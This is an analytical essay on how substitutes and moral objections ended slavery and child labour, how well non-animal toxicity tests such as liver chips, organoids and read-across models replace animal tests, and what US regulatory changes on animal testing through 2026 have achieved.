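In the United States, the cotton gin made slavery more profitable. The cotton that grew well across the inland South had seeds that clung to the fibre, and cleaning it by hand took so long that few farmers grew it. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, used wire teeth to pull the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds. Once cleaning was cheap, farmers could profit from growing far more cotton, which people still had to plant, weed and pick by hand.

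The cotton gin replaced labour in one task but increased demand for it in others, just as railways created more work for local delivery horses. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Most of the growth came from births. Over fifty years, owners and traders moved some 900,000 people from the eastern seaboard to new lands in the old Southwest.

Mechanical cotton pickers came much too late to explain emancipation in the United States. International Harvester began selling them in quantity only in the late 1940s. By the end of the 1960s machines harvested nearly all of the American crop, replacing sharecroppers and hired hands. Dello-Iacovo reports that the philosopher William MacAskill uses this delay to argue that mechanisation could not have been the immediate cause of American abolition.

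Slavery was still flourishing in the American South when it ended. Slave owners there had far more wealth and political power than the British planters, and Kaufmann and Pape conclude that only war could have defeated them. Eltis remarks that if Britain had cared only about its national income, it should have used its navy to protect an illegal slave trade into the South, and later to defend the Confederacy.

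### When does coercion pay?

Economists have tried to explain why forced labour appears in some places and disappears in others without assuming that people's morals differ. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), Evsey Domar argued that where workers are scarce and land is plentiful, a free peasant can farm alone and has no reason to work for a landlord unless the landlord pays very well. He concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work can exist together, but not all three. Where land is free, landowners who want to live off other people's labour therefore have to stop the workers from leaving.

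Suppose a planter spends £8 a year to feed and house an enslaved worker and £7 to prevent escape. If free workers demand £25 a year because they could farm empty land nearby, slavery saves the planter £10 a year per worker. If the population then grows until the land is full and the free wage falls to £12, slavery costs £3 a year more per worker than hiring. The planter would do better to free the workers and hire them back. Slavery would then end because it was no longer profitable, but the workers would still be poor and no machine would have replaced them.

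Domar recognised the difficulty that serfdom declined in England even though the Black Death had made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain this with a model in which employers spend money on coercion to make a worker's alternatives worse. Scarce labour has two opposite effects in the model. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing extra effort out of them. It also improves workers' alternatives, such as a job in a town or with a rival employer, which makes workers more expensive to hold and reduces what employers gain from coercion. The second effect may outweigh the first if workers can escape to towns, but coercion increases if there are no towns to escape to.

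The Caribbean after emancipation fits Domar's argument. Free workers would not accept the harsh discipline that had made sugar profitable, and European immigrants avoided the plantations. Planters in Trinidad and Guiana brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured workers from India, bound by contract for a fixed term. The planters still wanted cheap labour that couldn't easily leave, so the law that freed the slaves had taken away something they valued.

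In these models, a new machine can make coercing workers more or less profitable. The cotton gin made it more profitable by raising the value of a worker's output. A machine that does the work itself makes coercion less profitable, but it may also eliminate better jobs that other workers could have moved to.

### Child labour

Early factory machines often increased the demand for children. A spinning frame supplied the strength and much of the skill, leaving jobs that small, cheap workers could do, such as tying broken threads. In *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), Jane Humphries used more than 600 autobiographies by working men and found that boys started work younger as industry spread.

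Later machines replaced child workers. In American glassworks, boys carried and finished bottles for the glassblowers until Michael Owens built an automatic bottle machine in 1903. The share of American children aged 10 to 15 with a recorded job fell from about 18 per cent in 1900 to under 5 per cent in 1930. Many states passed minimum-age laws during the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show how much of the decline was due to law and how much to economics.

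In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), Carolyn Moehling used census records from 1880 to 1910 to test how much the laws contributed to the decline. Many of them barred children under 14 from factory work. If these laws were effective, employment should have fallen more for 13-year-olds than for 14-year-olds, and that difference should have been larger in states that passed such a law than in states that did not. Moehling found little sign of this. Child labour was falling in both groups of states, and the age limits contributed little.

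Rising incomes are a likely reason for the decline in child labour. In *Does Child Labor Decline with Improving Economic Status?* (2005), Eric Edmonds followed households in Vietnam during the rapid growth of the 1990s. Among those that escaped poverty, higher spending could explain about 80 per cent of the fall in child labour. These parents could now afford to keep their children at home, and most presumably hadn't changed their minds about whether children should work.

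In *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van show how a law might still end child labour. They assume that parents send children to work only when adult wages are very low, and that employers can use children in place of adults. Imagine a town of 100 adults and 100 children in which a child does half an adult's work. Parents keep their children at home if an adult earns at least £30. When the children work, labour is plentiful and the adult wage is £22, so every family needs its child's £11. When no children work, labour is scarcer and the adult wage is £35, so no family needs to send a child out. Either situation can last indefinitely. A ban moves the town from the first to the second, and parents would then keep their children at home even if nobody enforced it.

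In a poorer town, the same ban does harm. Suppose the adult wage is £18 when children work, giving a family £27, and rises only to £25 when they stop. The ban leaves families £2 worse off, and they still want to send their children to work. A related problem arose in India, where Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, found that child labour increased after it was restricted in 1986. Employers who risked a fine paid children less, and poor families made up for the lost income by sending more children to work.

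American laws seem to have had more effect later on. Adriana Lleras-Muney (2002), in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, studied the years from 1915 to 1939 and found that requiring one more year of school, partly by raising the age for a work permit, increased the schooling children completed by about 5 per cent. The lasting federal ban came only in 1938, after most of the decline in child labour. Economic growth probably caused most of that decline, while the laws took some of the remaining children out of work and made it harder for employers to return to child labour.

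### The four tests

| Test | British colonial slavery | US slavery | Child labour in rich countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the use still profitable when it ended? | Yes, though less so by 1833 | Yes | In some trades, but less than before |
| Which came first, substitute or objection? | Objection | Objection | They grew together |
| What happened to uses with no substitute? | They ended too, but Britain kept buying slave-grown goods | They ended too | Children went on working on farms |
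| Did the use return when it paid again? | No, though indentured labour partly replaced it | No, though other forced labour followed | Sometimes, illegally |

The abolition of slavery is the best evidence for the moral-change thesis. Britain kept its ban for decades while planters in Cuba and Brazil were still making money from slavery. In France, by contrast, Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 after the revolution had abolished it. British planters partly replaced slaves with indentured workers, but only after the law had forced them to look for an alternative. After the Civil War, states in the American South leased convicts to private employers, so the objection to slavery didn't extend to every kind of forced labour.

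Child labour looks more like a case where a substitute made it easier to act on a moral view. It has returned in places when employers were short of workers. In 2023 an American cleaning contractor paid a $1.5 million penalty for employing at least 102 children, some of them 13, on night shifts in slaughterhouses. The penalty is evidence that the ban on child labour still has support. In poorer countries the practice has never ended. The International Labour Organization and UNICEF counted about 138 million child labourers in 2024, most of them in farming.

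### How people differ from animals

Enslaved people helped to end slavery. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and eventually founded Haiti. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public shortly before the vote on emancipation. In the 1840s French abolitionists argued that France should free its slaves before Britain could stir them to revolt in a future war.

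The threat of revolt also made slavery more expensive. Daunton (2023) notes in a lecture that many captives had experience of warfare and that slaves outnumbered whites in the Caribbean by nine to one. British taxes helped to pay for the garrison in Jamaica. Resistance by animals adds much less to the cost of using them. Cattle sometimes break fences, but they don't plan uprisings, and a farmer can confine thousands of chickens with very little force.

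People can also escape and then tell others what happened to them. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published an account of his enslavement, and he toured Britain to promote it. About 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War, many of whom had been enslaved until recently. Working children grow up, and some vote or join unions. Animals can't advocate for themselves in these ways, as Dello-Iacovo points out, so they depend on humans to object for them.

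Abolition also caused a smaller economic loss than ending an animal use with no substitute would, because freed people could still work, whereas a farmer who stops killing pigs can no longer produce pork. Employers could no longer force people to work, but they could hire them, and society gained from what those people did with their freedom. A child who leaves a mill for school may likewise earn more as an adult.

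The arguments that persuaded British abolitionists are hard to apply to animals. The Dissenters held that Africans, as children of God, had reason and could achieve salvation, and that slavery was an obstacle to it. Few of them would have said that animals had reason or could be saved.

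## How well can tests without animals replace tests on animals?

Laboratory testing is one of the large uses of animals that substitutes have begun to displace but have not ended. An animal test produces information, so a substitute's information has to be at least as reliable. A farmer could see within a season whether a tractor pulled a plough as well as a horse, but finding out whether a safety test gave the right answer can take years and may depend on what happens to patients.

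### What a safety test has to do

Before a company gives a new drug to volunteers, it needs to know which organs the drug may harm, at what dose, and how far that dose exceeds the one needed to treat the disease. For an industrial chemical, regulators usually ask narrower questions, such as whether it burns skin, causes allergies or kills if swallowed. In a typical animal study, technicians give groups of rats, dogs or monkeys increasing doses, compare them with undosed animals, then kill them and examine their organs. A living body absorbs the drug, breaks it down and carries the products to every organ, so the study can reveal unexpected harm, though a rat may not react as a person would.

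Regulators call the substitutes new approach methodologies, or NAMs. US law now lists cell assays, organ chips and computer models alongside animal tests as types of nonclinical test, meaning any drug test outside human trials (National Toxicology Program slides, 2025).

Cell assays are the simplest tests without animals. *Distinct Roles of Matrigel* (2025) exposed liver cells in plates with 96 small wells to different concentrations of a drug for 48 hours, then measured how many survived to find the concentration that cut survival by half. The main weakness is the choice of cells. Laboratories have long used a line called HepG2, which came from a liver tumour and lacks much of the chemistry of a mature liver. Some drugs become poisonous only after the liver has broken them down, so they may leave HepG2 cells unharmed.

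An organoid is a cluster of cells, often grown from stem cells, that arranges itself into something like a tiny piece of an organ. *Development of an AI model for DILI-level prediction* (2025) describes how researchers exposed liver organoids to 30 compounds and photographed them daily to train a computer to grade the damage. Organoids exposed to the antihistamine chlorpheniramine kept growing into clear, hollow spheres, while those exposed to the cancer drug gefitinib were damaged.

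An organ-on-a-chip is a small device that holds human cells and reproduces some of the organ's working conditions. A lung chip, for example, stretches to imitate breathing, according to *Human Organ-on-a-Chip Technologies Offer Benefits Over Animal Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the agency that audits programmes for the US Congress. Computer models predict a chemical's effects from its structure and from past results for similar chemicals, without any new experiment.

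### One liver chip, from cells to result

The Boston company Emulate sells a chip that imitates the human liver. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, describe how they prepared and used it. The chip is a piece of clear, flexible polymer with two narrow channels separated by a membrane, whose pores are seven thousandths of a millimetre wide.

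Five days before adding the drug, technicians fill the upper channel with hepatocytes from human donors, the cells that do most of the liver's chemical work. The next day they cover the hepatocytes with a gel. A day later they add three other kinds of human liver cell to the lower channel, including the liver's resident immune cells and the cells that line its blood vessels. They check each chip under a microscope, then connect it to a machine that pumps nutrient fluid slowly through both channels, as blood would flow through a liver.

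The technicians then add the drug for about a week, at concentrations that vary between chips from a tenth of the peak level in a patient's blood to 1,000 times that level. On days one, three and seven they collect the fluid that has passed through the chips. They measure albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells produce, and ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of injured ones and that doctors look for in blood tests. Two people who don't know which drug the cells received also score photographs of them for damage. In this study a fall in albumin was usually the earliest sign of harm.

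The last step is to classify the drug by comparing the concentration that first harms the chip with the peak concentration in patients' blood. Suppose a drug peaks at 2 micrograms per millilitre in blood and first harms the chip at 60. The ratio is 30, so with a cut-off of 50 the drug counts as toxic. If harm first appeared at 400 micrograms per millilitre, the ratio would be 200 and the drug would pass. Fialuridine, a hepatitis drug that killed five patients in a 1993 trial, halved albumin production at a concentration below the peak in blood. A closely related compound had no such effect at 300 times the peak.

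The chip still relies on some animal products. The nutrient fluid contained serum from the blood of unborn calves, and the gel over the hepatocytes came from mouse tumours. Cortale's objection to cultivated meat also applies to these ingredients, though a laboratory needs far fewer animals for them than for dosing studies.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of toxic substances that a test flags, and specificity is the share of safe ones that it passes. If 100 of 1,000 drug candidates are toxic, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity would be expected to flag 80 of the toxic candidates and 90 of the 900 safe ones.

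| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 2.4 per cent of the drugs that pass the test are toxic, compared with 10 per cent of all those tested. But 90 of the 170 drugs it flags are safe, because far more safe drugs than toxic ones were tested. A company that abandoned every flagged drug would lose those 90, some of which might have been good medicines.

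Moving the cut-off to raise sensitivity lowers specificity, and vice versa. A test that calls every substance toxic has perfect sensitivity but is useless because it can't tell toxic substances from safe ones. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 85 per cent here.

### How liver chips and organoids have performed

Ewart and colleagues tested 27 drugs on 870 chips over 20 weeks. The people who dosed and analysed the chips did not know which drug was which. A consortium of drug companies had recommended many of the drugs, including seven toxic ones, each paired with a safer relative. The team compared the chip with liver spheroids, simpler balls of liver cells that companies already use.

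| Test | Toxic drugs flagged | Safe drugs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Spheroids | 8 of 19 | 2 of 3 |
| Liver-Chip, cut-off similar to that in earlier spheroid work | 12 of 15 | 3 of 3 |
| Liver-Chip, adjusted for drug bound to protein, new cut-off | 13 of 15 | 3 of 3 |

The widely quoted result of 87 per cent sensitivity and 100 per cent specificity comes from the last row. The researchers chose that row's cut-off after seeing the data, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without flagging a safe one, so the chip would probably do somewhat worse on new drugs. Three safe drugs are also far too few to establish perfect specificity. A test that wrongly flagged a third of all safe drugs would still clear all three about 30 per cent of the time. Many of the authors worked for Emulate, although two outside toxicologists verified the data.

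The article also says that a compound flagged by the chip has roughly an 87 per cent chance of harming people. That confuses the share of toxic drugs that the chip flags with the share of flagged drugs that are toxic. In the example of 1,000 candidates, the chip flags 80 per cent of the toxic drugs, and 47 per cent of the drugs it flags are toxic.

A bigger difficulty for replacing animals is that companies had already tested the study's toxic drugs on animals, judged them acceptable and given them to people. The study is therefore good evidence that the chip can detect toxic drugs that animal tests miss, but it cannot show whether the chip would detect those that animal tests rule out. Those drugs seldom reach people, so nobody knows which of them would have done harm.

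Ewart and colleagues propose using the chip before animal studies, so that companies can drop some compounds without testing them on animals. They estimate that routine use could be worth $3 billion a year to the industry, mainly because more of the drugs that enter trials would reach the market. A company could buy the chip for that reason and still run its usual animal studies on the compounds that passed, so the chip would replace animal tests only for the compounds it eliminated.

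One group has since tested organoids on 238 marketed drugs and reported 88.7 per cent sensitivity and 88.9 per cent specificity, according to the review *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances* (2026). In *High-Throughput Morphological Profiling of Patient-Derived Human Liver Organoids for Hepatotoxicity Hazard Identification*, Meyer, Garcia and colleagues (2026) grew organoids from six patients whose livers had reacted badly to drugs and one healthy donor. Their computer model flagged 94.4 per cent of 54 toxic compounds and classed 85 per cent of 20 safe ones as safe. These results are more persuasive than the Liver-Chip's on specificity, though Meyer and colleagues also optimised their cut-off. With only 20 safe compounds, their model's true specificity could plausibly be from 62 to 97 per cent.

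All these studies depend on the drugs being correctly classed as toxic or safe. Ewart and colleagues list chlorpheniramine, the antihistamine that left organoids unharmed, among the drugs that injured patients' livers, but the organoid researchers used a reference list that classes it as harmless. It did no visible damage to the chip, so whether the chip gave the right result depends on which list is used.

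GAO's *Human Organ-On-A-Chip* (2025) identifies several obstacles to wider use of the technology: a shortage of good human cells, too few benchmarks and validation studies, and reluctance among competing companies to share data. *A human liver organoid platform for hepatotoxicity assessment* (2026) calls its work exploratory and does not directly compare the platform with animals or established models.

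### Predicting toxicity from similar chemicals

Toxicologists have long used read-across, in which an expert judges an untested chemical by looking at a few similar ones. In 2018, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues automated this method in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, using hazard data on about 80,000 chemicals, much of it from registrations under the EU's chemicals law.

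The program describes each chemical by 881 structural features, such as the number of rings it contains. To compare two chemicals, it divides the number of features they share by the number found in at least one of them. If one has 40 features, the other has 50, and they share 36, the similarity is 36 divided by 54, or 67 per cent. A simple version of the model then uses only a chemical's similarity to the most similar chemical known to be toxic and to the most similar one known to be safe. A chemical much more similar to the toxic one gets a high probability of being toxic, while one that closely resembles both is hard to classify.

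The fuller version does this for 74 properties at once and also uses what else is known about the chemical itself. For example, it might predict eye irritation partly from the fact that the chemical burns skin. To check the model, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the chemicals, trained it on the rest, and compared its predictions with the official hazard classifications. They also searched the registrations for chemicals that companies had tested on animals more than once, and calculated how often a second test gave the same result.

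| Hazard | Toxic result repeated in a second animal test | Safe result repeated in a second animal test | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous if swallowed | 87% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Poisonous through the skin | 65% | 91% | 89% | 94% |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 68% | 83% | 98% | 75% |
| Eye irritation | 75% | 92% | 99% | 70% |
| Skin allergy (guinea pigs) | 70% | 95% | 80% | 96% |
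| Genetic damage | 51% | 97% | 76% | 92% |

The model identified more of the toxic chemicals than the animal tests did in every row, which is the basis for the claim that software beats animal testing. But for eye irritation, it flagged 30 per cent of the harmless chemicals as irritants, whereas a repeated rabbit test contradicted an earlier safe result only 8 per cent of the time. For poisoning by mouth, the animal test had slightly better balanced accuracy.

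The comparison also favours the model because a hazard classification reflects an expert's judgement of all the evidence on a chemical, which makes it more stable than the result of one animal test. Some of that evidence was read-across, so the model was partly predicting the results of its own method. A newly invented chemical will also have fewer known properties than the ones in the database. Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests* reports that when the study appeared, Mike Rasenberg of the European Chemicals Agency called it a good initiative but said "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer". Australia has since included the method in its chemicals legislation, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022).

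### An unreliable yardstick

Laboratories usually judge a new test by how well its results match those of the animal test it would replace. Suppose a rabbit test gives the correct answer for 80 out of 100 chemicals. A perfect substitute would match the rabbit test on only 80, and the other 20 would be counted as the substitute's mistakes. A substitute that was right about 90 chemicals would match on about 74, if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The highest score would go to a substitute that reproduced every rabbit result, including the 20 errors.

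Hartung (2019), in *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, therefore argues that researchers should not expect a method to match the results of single animal tests more often than repeats of those tests do. A higher match rate suggests that they have fitted the method too closely to the data or chosen unusually clear-cut chemicals. Hartung helped build the model that Luechtefeld and colleagues describe, so he has a stake in the argument, but it is sound.

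Repeatability seems to be worse for slower and more complicated tests. In a comparison Hartung cites, 121 repeated rodent cancer studies agreed only 57 per cent of the time. Cancer results in mice and rats predicted each other in 53 per cent of cases, which is about as good as chance. In tests for harm to reproduction, results from different species agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

These figures may make animal tests look somewhat worse than they are. Luechtefeld and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be more likely to repeat a test when a chemical is hard to assess. Their low figure for genetic damage also rests on only eight positive chemicals. Many tests, however, were repeated because each country used to require its own data, and two chemicals went through the rabbit eye test more than 90 times each.

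The poor repeatability of animal tests is a reason to look for something better, but it doesn't show that any particular substitute accurately predicts effects in people. A model trained on rat data can at best predict results in rats. For drugs, researchers can check a new test against what happened to patients, as Ewart and colleagues did. For most industrial chemicals there is little human evidence, because researchers don't deliberately give them to volunteers.

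### Do animal results carry over to people?

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Among treatments first tested on animals at least ten years earlier, 50 per cent had reached a human study, 40 per cent a randomised trial, and 5 per cent approval. The approval rate was 20 per cent for cancer and zero for mental health, though each group contained only about 15 treatments.

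The 5 per cent figure from Ineichen and colleagues is the share of treatments that regulators approved, whether or not the treatments had succeeded in animals. People often misread it. *The 5% Problem* (2026), for example, describes it as the share of treatments succeeding in animals that go on to approval. Half of the treatments counted had never been tried in people, so they don't show that animal results failed to predict human ones. Regulators approved about one in ten of those that did reach a human study. For nearly a third, the first published animal experiment came after the first human one.

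The same study reports 86 per cent "concordance" between animal and human results, but this figure is a ratio of success rates, averaged across treatments. Overall, researchers reported good results in 79 per cent of animal studies and 62 per cent of human ones. An average of such ratios can hide large differences. If one treatment worked in 80 per cent of animal studies and 40 per cent of human studies, and another had the reverse figures, the average ratio would be about one. That would suggest perfect agreement, although the animal studies had predicted the human results poorly for both treatments.

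Other estimates are similarly discouraging. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for injured rodents and found that 20 per cent had led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with a known outcome, only three were new drugs that regulators had approved for the purpose tested, although another 29 were approved for something else. Bad animal studies partly explain this. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses, and often fail to assign the animals to groups at random.

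All of this concerns whether treatments work, which is a separate question from whether animal tests keep dangerous drugs away from people. Campaigners often treat these as one question when they say that 90 per cent of drugs that pass animal tests fail in humans. Nahle (2022), in *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, quotes a higher figure of more than 95 per cent from a US government institute, but that covers the whole process from choosing a biological target to approval.

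A safety test can be useful even if most of the drugs that pass it fail in trials. If only one in ten of the safe drugs in the earlier example works, 81 of the 830 that passed the test will succeed and 90 per cent will fail. Without the test, all 1,000 would have entered trials, 90 would have succeeded and 91 per cent would have failed. The test hardly changes the failure rate, but it prevents volunteers from being given 80 toxic drugs, while also rejecting nine drugs that would have succeeded.

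Many drugs fail because they don't work. Ewart and colleagues base their economic model partly on Richard Harrison's review of later-stage trials that failed between 2013 and 2015. Harrison attributed about half the failures to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to safety. Liver injury causes 13 per cent of the safety failures. On those figures, even a flawless liver test would prevent only about 3 per cent of all failures. The slogan also leaves out what the alternative would achieve. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing animal research with fields that use few animals, such as medical device development, because success may be just as rare there.

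Animal tests miss some serious dangers. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and people, but animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect that involves a virus rodents don't carry. But nobody can count how many drugs would have harmed people if animal tests had not stopped them.

### How far replacement has gone

Replacement is nearly complete for skin and eye irritation. Manufacturers grow human skin cells into a layered sheet, and a laboratory puts the chemical on top, rinses it off and measures how many cells survive. If half or fewer do, the chemical counts as an irritant. Similar tissue models replace the surface of the eye, and another test uses eyes from slaughtered cattle. International test guidelines include these methods, and since 2016 EU chemicals rules have required companies to try them before using a rabbit. Substitutes work well here because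 the chemical acts where it lands, within minutes or days, and the regulator wants a simple classification.

Tests without animals can only partly replace animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, which are proteins that drug companies design to attach to one target in the human body. Many don't attach to the equivalent target in rodents, so companies have tested them on monkeys, but those results can also mislead. In London in 2006, six volunteers became critically ill after taking an antibody called TGN1412 at a tiny fraction of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Scientists later reproduced the dangerous immune reaction in human blood cells, so a human cell test was better than the monkey test at detecting that danger, but only once they knew what to look for and how to set up the test. The US Food and Drug Administration has made antibodies an early focus of its plans to reduce animal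 testing, while BioSpace's *FDA, NIH accelerate shift away from animal research* reports scientists' doubts about safety. Ewart and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the Liver-Chip on drugs of this type.

Animal tests for effects that involve the whole body or take a long time are much further from being replaced. A drug may be harmless until the liver converts it into something that damages the kidneys. A rodent cancer study usually lasts two years, but the liver chips ran for about a week after dosing began. Ewart and colleagues left out one recommended drug, pemoline, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction, and reproducing that reaction would probably require a chip with more kinds of immune cell. A laboratory testing whether a chemical affects reproduction has to consider fertility, the placenta, the embryo and the later development of the young, and no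 current device covers all of these.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting long-term effects with computers. In *Modeling Chronic Toxicity*, Helma, Vorgrimmler and colleagues (2018) predicted the lowest dose that causes harm over long exposure. For chemicals similar to ones already in the database, their predictions varied no more than the animal results themselves, but the errors were larger for unfamiliar chemicals. The cancer and reproductive tests that are hardest to replace are also among the tests whose results differ most between animals, so researchers have no good standard for proving that a substitute works.

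Animals are even harder to replace in basic research, where a scientist may want to learn how a brain forms memories rather than predict a yes-or-no result. Cells on a chip can answer some of the smaller questions, but scientists must already know enough about the organ to build the chip.

### Spira, Revlon and the rabbits

The Draize rabbit eye test dates from 1944 and is named after the American toxicologist John Draize. A technician puts a substance in the eye of a conscious rabbit and scores the damage over the following days. In 1971 Weil and Scala published a comparison of laboratories that had tested the same substances on rabbits' eyes and skin. The results varied widely between laboratories, but companies kept using the test.

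Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher and former union activist, targeted the Draize rabbit eye test because it was painful, easy to describe and hard to defend as a way to test make-up. He first asked the cosmetics company Revlon to spend a tiny share of its revenue on finding an alternative, without success. In April 1980 he and his allies took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, in which they asked how many rabbits Revlon blinded for beauty's sake. By the end of the year Revlon had promised $750,000 to Rockefeller University for research into alternatives. Other cosmetics companies followed, and in 1981 industry money helped to found the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing at Johns Hopkins University. Luechtefeld and Hartung did their work on computer prediction there decades later.

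This is a clear case of induced substitution. Evidence that the rabbit test was unreliable had been available for nine years, but companies hadn't looked seriously for an alternative. Revlon then provided money within months of a threat to its reputation. Spira needed enough lipstick buyers to be uncomfortable that paying for research would cost Revlon less than ignoring him, but he didn't need most of them to give anything up.

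Some of the technology would have been developed without the campaign, since doctors were already learning to grow human skin for burn patients. But they had no reason to find out whether tests on lab-grown skin could identify irritants as well as tests on rabbits, and regulators did not accept the skin tests until the 2000s.

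## What have US rule changes on animal testing done so far?

A company may have a good substitute for an animal test and still use animals, because it needs a regulator's permission and expects the regulator to want animal data. Since 2022, Congress and several federal agencies have been changing the rules behind that expectation. Most of the changes allow companies to use substitutes but don't require it. None bans drug testing on animals, and nobody knows whether American laboratories now use fewer animals.

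### Four kinds of rule

A rule that requires animal tests keeps animals in use even when a substitute is cheaper and more accurate. If the rule permits alternatives, the company can choose, and it will usually pick whatever is cheapest and most likely to satisfy the regulator. Rules can also make animal tests a last resort. The US Toxic Substances Control Act has done this since 2016, when Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce and replace tests on vertebrates as far as practicable.

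A ban forbids an animal test even if nothing can replace it. The EU has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals since 2013, although toxicologists then had no full replacement for several of the longer tests. So M, the most that people would sacrifice to avoid doing wrong, must have exceeded A, the advantage of using the animals. The sacrifice was modest because companies could keep using thousands of existing ingredients.

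### From animal tests to nonclinical tests

Before 2022, federal drug law listed "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" among the things the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could demand before a company tried a new drug on people. FDA reviewers usually expected studies in two species, a rodent and a larger animal such as a dog or monkey. Congress added the words about animals in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Politicians and campaigners often describe the provision as an 80-year-old mandate, and Species Unite's *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing* dates it to 1938, but the 1938 law required evidence of safety without mentioning animals.

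The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 became law in December 2022 as section 3209 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. *New approach methodologies in neurotherapeutics development* explains that it replaced earlier legal wording with "nonclinical tests", a term that covers tests with or without animals. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* traces much of the shift towards non-animal methods to a 2007 National Research Council report, which led several agencies to collaborate on rapid cell tests and computer predictions.

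The Act also removed a requirement for animal studies of biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological drugs. According to *Non-signaling protein therapeutics*, regulators had rarely learned anything useful from animal studies of biosimilar antibodies that they couldn't learn from experience with the original. Biosimilars are one of the easier cases for giving up animal testing, because patients have already taken the original drug.

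The 2022 Act removed the legal requirement for animal tests and permitted alternatives. It didn't oblige the FDA to accept any particular alternative, or even to rewrite its regulations, which continued to refer to animal studies.

Permission to skip animal tests may change little if companies are unsure how the FDA will respond. Suppose an animal study costs $3 million and a set of tests without animals costs $500,000. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that reviewers will ask for the animal study anyway, causing a delay that costs the company $40 million. The expected cost of starting with the non-animal tests is then $500,000 plus a tenth of the $43 million for the study and the delay, or $4.8 million, so the company uses animals. If the chance of refusal falls to 5 per cent, the expected cost is $2.65 million and the company switches, even though the law hasn't changed.

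### The FDA roadmap

In April 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary released a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety. The agency said it wanted such tests to become the exception within three to five years. It started with monoclonal antibodies, for which monkey tests are expensive and often misleading. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys at up to $50,000 each, or as much as $7.2 million for the monkeys alone, according to FDA figures in Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

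*AI-Enabled Reduction of Animal Use in Cardiovascular Translational Medicine* reports that the roadmap recommends cutting routine six-month monkey studies to three months if one-month studies and tests without animals raise no concerns. A shorter study is cheaper and spares each monkey three months of dosing. But it doesn't necessarily use fewer monkeys, because that depends on the number of dose groups and how many animals are in each. Skipping a study altogether would reduce monkey use more.

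Later in 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on antibodies that act on a single target. Under it, companies could replace some animal studies with other evidence if scientists already know enough about that kind of drug to predict its harmful effects. In March 2026 the agency issued more general draft guidance on how to validate new approach methodologies, which it presented as a move away from animal testing as the default. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), the draft gives principles for designing and reporting studies but doesn't assess any specific method. It also doesn't cover drug discovery, the earlier search for promising compounds. Guidance of this kind leans towards alternatives, but it doesn't bind companies or the FDA.

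In *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, covers a paper by experts who say the roadmap has had some effect in its first year. They expect it will be hard to expand the use of the new methods and to get other countries to accept them. Companies usually want to sell a drug in many countries. If the FDA accepts a three-month monkey study but a regulator in another large market requires six months, the company will probably run the longer study and submit it to both.

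The FDA has published guidance and examples but no count of the animals that companies would have used without the roadmap, so the roadmap's success so far is mostly procedural. According to Nexithon Technologies, formal FDA qualification was still pending in October 2026 for the liver chip that Ewart and colleagues tested. Companies can nevertheless submit data from methods that lack this qualification.

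### The rule of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the FDA issued a rule to bring its regulations into line with the 2022 Act. The FDA (2026) says the rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" and removes wording that could suggest only animal data are acceptable. It doesn't ban any animal studies, change the standard of evidence or impose new costs on companies. The rule applies to drugs and biological products. Medmarc's *FDA Moves Decisively on Alternatives to Animal Testing* (2026) says regulations on medical devices didn't need the same change because they don't prescribe animal tests.

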